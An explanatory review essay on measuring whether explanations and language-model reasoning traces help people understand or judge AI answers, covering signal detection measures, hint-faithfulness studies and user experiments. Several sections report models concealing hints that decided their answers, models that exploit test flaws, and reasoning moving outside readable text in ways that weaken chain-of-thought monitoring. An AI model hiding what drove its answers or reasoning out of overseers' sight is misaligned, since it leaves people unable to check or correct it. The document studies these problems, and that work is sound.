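| Transfer to a new case | At most how many names would it examine in an alphabetical list of 1,000? | They can apply the rule elsewhere | Whether they learned the rule from the display or already knew it |

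These measures can give conflicting results even for the same person. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn how a simulated AI sorted jagged curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a dip, and a coloured overlay marked that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more.

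Of the 51 people whose overlay was always accurate, 23 got at least 16 predictions right. Only 12 of those 23 could say that the AI looked for peaks and dips. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. Abstract curves are hard to describe, so some of these 11 may have known more than they could say. Others may have learned to use the overlay without working out the rule.

Self-ratings were a worse test of understanding. For some participants, the researchers moved the overlay so that only 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. These people predicted little better than chance (54% and 53%), but about four in ten still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with about six in ten of those who saw the accurate overlay. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy when the overlay was accurate, but mostly did not otherwise. Someone looking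 at a misleading display therefore has little reason to trust their sense that they understand it.

### When an easier test misleads

A *proxy task* is an exercise that stands in for the work people will actually do with a system. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a common proxy task with the real one, which was to judge from a photograph whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

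In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, other people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Which explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
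| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The proxy task wrongly predicted which explanation people would prefer in the real task, and did not show that one of them would help people catch more mistakes. People's preferences in the real task would also have misled a designer, because they preferred the explanation with which they missed more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

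They suggest that people have to study the explanations to predict the AI, but can ignore them when judging food. In a smaller study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention. If so, asking people to think aloud changes how they use the display.

None of this makes prediction a bad measure of understanding. As in the apartment-price experiments, it is simply a different ability from catching mistakes.

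Satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age for imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the public pension. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as a statement that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run. The third got reasons, such as that a person with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments.

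Everyone then worked on new cases without help. People who had been given reasons were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. But the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

For language models, researchers often test whether an explanation of one answer helps people predict the answer to a related question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked if eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. It then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there, contrary to what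 its explanation implied.

Chen and colleagues found that the answers readers inferred from a model's explanations matched its actual answers to yes-or-no questions about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with how well it predicted the model's answers. The test could at least detect very bad explanations, because the match fell from 83% to 38% when they made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen. But they didn't test how well people predicted the answers without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

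In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of six percentage points to a loss of two, depending on how the researchers had altered the questions.

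Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people modestly. But confidence rose sharply while accuracy rose only two points, which critics of displays would also predict. Even those two points might have come from having a second try, because nobody answered twice without an explanation.

Studies that use language models as readers have produced conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations helped other models predict their behaviour in every case tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, and found that ordinary explanations gave readers no advantage over the transcript alone. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak readers but misled strong ones.

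People may not learn what these readers learn. Hong and Roth's model readers gained about 15 or 30 percentage points from explanations, depending on the reader, but agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did better on a narrower task, judging what an explanation implies. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

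### Sensitivity and bias

When people accept or reject a machine's answers, a researcher has to count both the right answers and the wrong answers they accept. For example, if two groups use different displays and each judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the researcher would compare the groups on both counts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 40 |
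| Correct judgements, out of 200 | 110 (55%) | 130 (65%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Bias (c) | −1.06 | −0.14 |

Group A accepts nearly everything and is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It would still score higher, 90 to 70, if the researcher counted only the right answers people accepted.

*Signal detection theory* separates these two things. It assumes that each answer gives a person an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the person accepts every answer whose impression is above some cut-off. Impressions of right answers form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong answers form another with the same spread. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Bias* is how high or low the person sets the cut-off. The formulas are

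d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.282. For group A, d′ is 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44. For group B, it is 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78. Someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all would have a d′ of 0, however many they accepted. A negative c means that a person accepts answers readily.

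If group B lowered its cut-off until it also accepted 90 right answers, it would accept about 69 wrong ones, still fewer than group A's 80.

Accuracy ranks these two groups correctly only because half the machine's answers are wrong. If 90% were right, group A would judge 83% of them correctly and group B 69%, although neither group's ability had changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures such as accuracy and agreement with an AI can hide a shift in the cut-off.

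Accepting answers readily is sometimes reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the best cut-off depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. It also describes a correction for short tests. Someone who accepts all four of the right answers they see has an acceptance share of 1, which makes z infinite, so researchers add a half to the count and one to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5.

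Real results can mislead in the same way as the invented ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people who read a model's reasoning accepted more right answers than people who read arguments for and against the answer (75% vs. 68%), but they also accepted more wrong ones (54% vs. 47%).

A test of whether people can find errors needs to include error-free examples, since a person who flags everything will catch every error. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people check reasoning in six formats. People reported an error in 19% of the error-free examples in the most popular format, which sets out a plan before carrying it out, compared with 8% for plain step-by-step text. Each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements, so the difference could be due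 to chance.

### Comparison groups

A group with *no display* shows what people already knew or could learn from the machine's behaviour alone. Buçinca and colleagues had two such groups for the food task. People were right 46% of the time without any AI, 68% when they saw only its recommendations, and 74% when they also saw explanations, so most of the improvement came from the recommendations.

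Comparing the display with a static text that gives the same information tests whether watching the steps unfold adds anything to reading about them. The R5 experiments lacked this comparison. The text has to include every step in the display, whereas the still pictures in the homework study of the binomial heap left some out.

A *plausible but false trace* tests whether people do better merely because they have something detailed to look at. If they do equally well with a true trace and a false one, they are not using what either contains. Baer and colleagues used misplaced overlays in this way, but every participant had an overlay, so the study can't show whether a bad one was useless or worse than nothing. Adding a group with no display would settle that. Researchers who use a false trace should tell participants the truth afterwards.

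Comparing a live display with a replayed one tests whether people benefit from seeing each step as it happens. Both groups need to see the same run at the same speed and have the same ability to pause. Otherwise, the replay group might do better because it had more time to think.

Hase and Bansal add some rules for the test. The test cases should differ from the ones people saw explained, so that the explanation can't give away the answer. The machine should be right in some cases and wrong in others, so that people can't do well by solving the problem themselves. People should also have to answer every question, or they could skip the hard ones.

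### An experiment with binary search

A complete experiment could show the search program to adults who have never programmed. The researchers would assign them at random to five groups, and everyone would watch the same 12 searches of ordered lists for the same length of time.

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| No display | The list, the target and the answer |
| Static text | The same, with the full step log printed beside it |
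| Live log | The log filling in row by row as the program, slowed down, takes each step |
| Replayed log | The answer first, then the same rows at the same speed |
| False log | As in the replay, but the rows show a left-to-right search that reaches the same answer |

The display then disappears. People rate their understanding and describe the program's method. Two markers who don't know which group each person was in give the description a point for each of three ideas: the program checks the middle item, discards half the range, and works only on a sorted list. People also predict which number the program will check after 21 when searching for 42.

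For the main measure, people see 20 results from lists that are out of order and judge whether this program produced each one. Ten results are genuine, and ten come from a damaged copy. For example, on the list with 21 and 27 swapped, the genuine program finds only 27, but someone who believed the false log would expect it to find both. The researchers use these judgements to calculate d′ and bias for each person. The test ends with the questions from the earlier table about finding a fault, choosing an intervention and searching 1,000 names (the program would examine at most ten).

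Participants take no test before the training. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without one, and a test might prompt people to predict the program's steps, which could itself help them learn.

The researchers should publish their main measure and sample size before they start. With seven independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups, they need about 64 people in each group, or 320 across all five. But the difference between the live log and the static text may be much smaller. If it is 0.23 standard deviations, the average advantage of animation over still pictures in Berney and Bétrancourt's review, they need about 300 people in each group.

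If displays improve understanding, people with a true log should have a higher d′ than people with no display. If displays produce only a feeling of understanding, their self-ratings should be higher but their d′ should not. To test whether watching is enough, researchers could ask half the people in the live and replay groups to predict each row before it appears. They could also add a group that sees the raw changes in the computer's memory. If raw operations have to be analyzed before they help observers, this group should do no better than people with no display.

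## Whether a language model's displayed reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A language model's reasoning trace is harder to check than the log of a binary search, because nobody has a correct account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have to test the trace indirectly.

### Text that goes back into the model

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it runs its network over all the text so far, including what it has just written. A reasoning trace consists of the tokens the model produces before its final answer.

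Suppose a model multiplies 23 by 47. It writes that 23 × 40 is 920, that 23 × 7 is 161, and that the total is 1,081. When it works out the total, 920 and 161 are already part of its input. If someone changed 161 to 171 just before that step, a model that relied on the text would answer 1,091. A trace can therefore be part of the computation. The search program's log is not, so deleting a row from it would not affect the search.

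But the trace doesn't show how the network produces any one token. The text doesn't show how the model got 161, and the model may have used a method quite unlike the one people learn at school, as Claude did for 36 + 59. Changing the digit might also leave the answer at 1,081, which would mean that the model either corrected the error or had another way of finding the total.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the trace matters more on long problems. Nearly all leading models have a fixed number of layers, and results pass only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces a token. This limits how many steps the model can carry out in a row in one run. To send a result from a late layer back to an early one, it has to write something down and run again. If a problem needs enough steps in sequence, the model therefore has to put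 some of its working in the trace. People may not be able to understand that working, but models tend to use words much as people do because they learn from so much human writing.

Training usually rewards a model only for its final answer. A program checks the answer, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct answers, whether or not each step was sound. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that an early version of its R1 model mixed English and Chinese in its traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company retrained the model to write readable English, and its accuracy fell. The text that helps a model most may not be the easiest for people to follow.

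### What users of the leading products see

Most people who use a leading product never see the model's raw reasoning trace. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kambhampati and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold it for commercial reasons, though they charge customers for it. Users see a summary instead. DeepSeek's R1 shows the full trace, which often runs to several pages even for a simple problem.

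A summary may not accurately reflect the trace, which itself may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Outside researchers don't have the raw text to check the summary against, so many study *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

Korbak and colleagues raise a separate argument against showing raw traces, unrelated to commercial secrets. If users could read the traces and complain about them, companies might come under pressure to train the traces to look safe, which could make them a worse guide to the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing the traces.

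### Hints that the trace leaves out

One way to test a trace is to check whether it mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models, giving them multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one. Some hints were innocent, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A.

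The models' displayed reasoning usually didn't show how they reached their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints involving unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19% for R1.

The traces that left out the hint were also substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so greater length was a sign of a less complete trace. The reason may be that a model has to write more to justify an answer it would not otherwise have chosen. In one example, the model has to pick which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish, which is wrong. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

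Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

The researchers thought training a model on harder problems might help, because it would have to rely more on its trace. When they trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding, it mentioned hints more often, but the rate stopped rising at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

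These results show that a trace can omit what decided the answer. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where people rarely include the answer in the question. The questions were also easy enough that the models may not have needed a trace. The researchers acknowledge that it might be harder for a model to omit its real reasons when it can solve a problem only by writing out the steps.

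### Newer models and different judges

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint and depended on it.

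By this measure, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Anthropic had reported for it.

R1 may have changed between the two studies, but the tests differed too. Young worded the hints more explicitly and used a different judge with a looser standard. A second method of scoring the same traces first searched them for telltale phrases, then sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The two methods often disagreed:

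| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
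| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most for the professor. A phrase search counts any trace that repeats what the professor believes, while the judge also checks whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model mentioned the professor in its first sentence and then argued for the answer as if it had worked it out alone, the two methods would score that trace differently. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, concludes that a figure such as 39% is not an objective property of a model. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

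How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Models in this study most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, but in Anthropic's experiment R1 acknowledged hints involving unauthorised access less often than hints in general. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured on one set of hints therefore may not apply to whatever influences a model in practice.

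Young compared models and found no consistent link between the length of their traces and how often they mentioned hints. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, which came from comparing traces that mentioned a hint with traces that didn't. A model that generally writes long traces could mention hints often and still write its longest traces when it doesn't mention one.

The largest gap in the study was between the trace and the final answer. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. The hint appeared in 93% of traces from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but another possible explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who read only the answers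 would have missed most of the evidence. Young did not test reasoning summaries, but a summary that left out the mention of the hint would hide the same evidence.

### An incomplete account or a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the network does many things at once and any readable account has to leave most of them out.

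Researchers ran the hint test on three small open-weight models and found, as others had, that most traces did not mention the hint (at least 80% in every setting). They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. If this changed the answer, the model must have been using the trace. With the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for one model and mostly in fewer than 20% for the other two. The researchers also trained a model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time. For the model with the 20% to 40% rate, at least half of the traces that qualified for this test had a step that mattered to the answer.

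They also found that some of a hint's influence passes through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention the hint. For example, a hint that favours fish could lead the model to write arguments for fish, which then push it towards that answer. A reader of those arguments sees a real cause of the answer, but can't see why the model argued for fish.

Zaman and Srivastava had the models answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this was close to 90%. They take the rise from one attempt to 16 as a sign that many traces were merely incomplete. The 90% figure calls for caution because a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A user normally gets one trace, which at that rate would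 usually leave out the hint. For hints in the form of black squares or attached data, extra attempts made little difference.

The 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes the modest claim that missing hint words alone don't prove a trace unfaithful. This is correct, and a good reason not to discard a whole trace because it omits something. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose fish, because the missing hint is the explanation they need.

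### Which sentence mattered?

Even if a trace contained everything important, readers would still have to work out which parts the model used. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can do this.

The researchers took traces that R1 and another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 primary-school arithmetic problems. They split each trace into sentences and chose one as the target. Then they deleted an earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. They always took the model's most likely next token so that random variation would not affect the result.

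A language model rated from 0 to 10 how similar the new sentence was to the original. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had mattered, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it hadn't. The researchers ignored ratings in between, and agreed with the model's ratings in all 200 cases they checked by hand.

They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four highlighted sentences, only one of which had mattered. It also showed how the target would begin without the sentence that mattered. One question used a problem that asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace went roughly as follows, with the four choices marked.

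| Step | What the model wrote | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okay, James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each is 60 m | B |
| 3 | The task is to find the weekly total | |
| 4 | Hmm, break this down step by step | C |
| 5 | First, understand the components | D |
| 6 | He does 3 sprints a session, 3 times a week | |
| Target | Each sprint is 60 metres | |

The correct answer is C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of stating the length of a sprint. B contains the 60 metres that the target repeats, but the problem gives the same number, so the model can still find it when B is removed.

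Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions, and the best scorers earned a bonus. On average they got 29% right, two more questions than the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a science or technology background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often. Spending longer on a question didn't help.

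Agreement among participants did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. On 25 questions, half of the total, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Guessing would do at least that well about once in 14 tries.

People scored 37.8% on R1's traces and only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. A score below chance usually means something is drawing people to the wrong answers. The sprint question suggests that readers may look for the sentence that supplies the facts, when the one that matters may be a phrase that changes what the model does next. But each model had only about 25 questions, so a few odd ones could account for much of the difference.

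### What the deletion test measures

Levy and colleagues measured whether a deletion changed the next sentence, not whether it changed the answer. That test is too narrow to support their conclusion that people's interpretation of a trace fundamentally differs from the model's process. In the sprint example, deleting C may have changed only the order in which the model stated its facts. The model might have given the length of a sprint one sentence later and still reached 540 metres. A person who chose B might have misunderstood what affects the model's wording but still understood the arithmetic.

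The test also underestimates the influence of sentences whose content appears elsewhere. The length of the sprint appears in both the problem and B, so the model can still find it after B is deleted. Deleting B therefore tells us little about whether the model was using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a similar case in which a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. They take this to show that the model wasn't relying on that step, but the step may have been one of several routes to the answer.

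They also warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model might behave oddly because the text is unfamiliar, not because the missing step was important. This concern applies less to deleting a single sentence than to replacing a whole trace with dots.

Another limitation is that the problems were easy. Both models solved all of them, and may have needed little or no written working to do so. A better test would use problems that a model gets wrong when it doesn't write out its steps, and would ask readers which deletion from the trace changes a number or the final answer. Readers might do much better on this test, because the model would be more likely to behave as the logic of the problem suggests.

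Still, the participants knew exactly what the researchers had done and saw how the target would change, which is help that people reading a trace normally don't have. The result is good evidence that readers can't tell which sentences influence what a model writes next, at least on simple arithmetic.

### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace explains a model's answer only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They give examples of traces that fail each condition. In one, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's, so the model must have done some of the work outside them.

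They think this happens partly because the network works on many things in parallel. To divide 24 by 3, it may recall the answer, recognise part of the eight times table and do the division at the same time. A trace presents steps in sequence, so it can describe only one of these routes. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. They would keep the traces, which help people communicate with models and check the models' work, but would require separate evidence before using them as explanations.

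Kambhampati and colleagues object even to the word "reasoning". DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's traces, where the model seems to have a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a model writes "aha", the only difference on its next run is that the input is one token longer, whereas a person says it after something has changed in their mind.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because the network must have done something to make "aha" the likely next token, and one extra token can change everything that follows, as "Hmm, let me break this down" apparently did in the sprint problem. Still, the argument is a good reason not to assume that "aha" means what it would mean from a person.

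Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained models to find paths through mazes, using traces from A*, a standard search method. Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every step a model writes. The models often found a correct path after an invalid trace. The researchers also trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the trace for a different maze. These models were about as accurate as those trained on correct traces, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two kinds. *Beyond Semantics* reports that the models trained on swapped traces did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

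A trace can therefore improve a model's answers without making sense as an account of them. These models learned maze-solving from artificial data, though, which didn't teach them to use words as people do. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which could give its traces a meaning that the maze traces lacked. But the same group found similar results when it trained ordinary language models to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect traces were more accurate than models trained on correct ones. Existing models also don't seem to need everything they write. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the steps barely hurt performance.

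Korbak and colleagues agree that traces are incomplete but argue that observers can still learn a good deal from them about how a model is approaching a task. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written in their traces that they were going to do so.

These positions are largely compatible. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces need not have a meaning that people can interpret. What a trace contains is better evidence than what it leaves out. If a model writes that it will choose B because the attached data lists B as the answer, the reader has learned something worth checking. A reader learns very little from a trace that mentions no such data, because the hint experiments show that models often use a hint without mentioning it. Yet many people are reassured when a trace shows no sign of a problem. Whether reading traces makes people better at judging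 answers is a separate question, since even an unfaithful trace might contain a mistake that a careful reader would notice.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

The strongest reason to expect reasoning traces to be informative is that long chains of steps have to pass through them. This depends on how the model works and may be getting less true. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent leading models are improving at tasks they attempt without written reasoning.

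Developers can also change the design so that models need to write less text to reach an answer. In a *recurrent-depth* model, the network passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can carry out more steps in a row without writing anything down. With enough passes, a model could multiply 23 by 47 internally. It might still write out 920 and 161, but changing them would no longer change its answer.

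In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses this technique. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that Astra appears to make only limited use of it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra's traces were much less informative than those of earlier models, but worried that OpenAI could extend the technique until they were useless. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, feared that later models might reason almost entirely outside text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had worked to keep traces informative since its first reasoning models and that this remained a core research goal.

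## Whether reading the reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

Suppose a model multiplying 23 by 47 writes that 23 × 7 is 151, and then answers 1,071. A reader who checks that line knows the answer is wrong, even if the network got to 1,071 some other way. So a trace doesn't have to be faithful to help people judge an answer. But a long, orderly trace could make a wrong answer look carefully worked out.

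Some recent experiments tested which effect is larger by counting how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Others asked people to find a flaw in the reasoning, or only to rate how clear it was, but people can find a flaw or rate the reasoning as clear without getting better at judging answers.

### Eight hard problems

Palod and colleagues used problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to be able to follow the reasoning but not solve the problems, since someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the reasoning. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

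One problem gave four options for the value of an integral, which is the area under a curve. R1 used a symmetry to remove the awkward part of the formula, checked that this shortcut was valid, and chose the right option, π²/4 − 2.

Five groups of about 25 people took part. One saw only the answers, and another also saw R1's full traces. A third saw another model's summaries of those traces. The fourth saw an argument for the answer that a model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards by a model.

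| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

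*False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with the trace would accept 75 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so their false trust is 54/129, or 41.9%. The last two columns also follow from the acceptance rates, using the formulas given earlier.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the trace accepted about 15 more right answers in every 100 than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Sensitivity was 0.57 with the trace, about the same as with arguments for and against, and 0.16 with only the answer, hardly better than guessing. The trace figures don't fit the paper's description of traces and after-the-fact explanations as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right.

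The paper also says that only showing arguments for and against the answer helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone.

These results don't prove that traces help. A gap in sensitivity as large as the one between the trace and the answer alone would occur by chance about one time in nine, even if all the judgements were independent. They weren't, because each person made eight, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The gain was also small. People with the trace judged nearly five of the eight answers correctly, compared with just over four for people without it. People with the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so it gave them little protection against being misled.

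False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. The figures over 40% come from a test in which half the answers were wrong. If nine in ten answers were right, and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in that test, false trust would be about 7% with the trace and 9% without it.

### When people call the trace helpful

After each judgement, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They said yes 56.5% of the time for the trace, the lowest rate for any kind of text, and 83% of the time for the argument in favour of the answer, the highest. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, without seeing the trace, so it played no part in producing R1's answer.

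These ratings also provide the best evidence that traces persuade people. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. Readers can work out from the published rates how many right and wrong answers each figure includes.

| How people rated the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 89% | about 84% |
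| Not helpful | about 53% | about 22% |

People who found the trace helpful accepted nearly everything and could hardly tell right from wrong. Those who found it unhelpful did much better.

People rated whether a trace was helpful after they had judged the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. The ratings therefore don't show that finding a trace helpful caused people to accept the answer. The traces that people called unhelpful also led to wrong answers more often, about 56% of the time, compared with 45% for those they called helpful. A trace that makes no sense to the reader may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong.

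### Arguments for and against

The model that wrote the two-sided arguments was not told whether R1's answer was right. For the integral, its case against the answer included the point that a sign error would give π²/4 + 2, but R1 had made no such error. Perhaps readers notice when the case against an answer lists only mistakes that someone might make, but the study did not test how readers used the arguments.

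People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than people who read the trace. Sensitivity was nearly the same, so the two groups differed mostly in bias. Arguments for and against would suit someone for whom accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. For someone who minds the two mistakes equally, these data give no reason to prefer the arguments to the trace.

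Designers can also give people the evidence instead of an account of the reasoning. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had taken from documents. Compared with the document alone, a language model's explanation made them accept more answers, and a tool that found relevant passages made them accept fewer. People using the passages tended to reject too many answers. When the answer was a list or a summary, people were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the document alone, perhaps because the evidence was spread across many places.

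### Finding a flaw in the steps

Lim and colleagues asked 50 students to look for planted errors in reasoning about easy problems. They conclude that people prefer formats that make them worse at checking. Their main evidence is that students raised more false alarms with the plan (5 of 26 judgements) than with plain steps (2 of 26). But a gap at least this large would occur about two times in five even if the two formats worked equally well.

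Which format people preferred is just as uncertain. Thirteen people chose the plan as the most helpful format overall, and eleven chose the plain steps. But people found the plain steps easier to understand (4.12 out of 5, against 3.62 for the plan) and were slightly more willing to rely on them.

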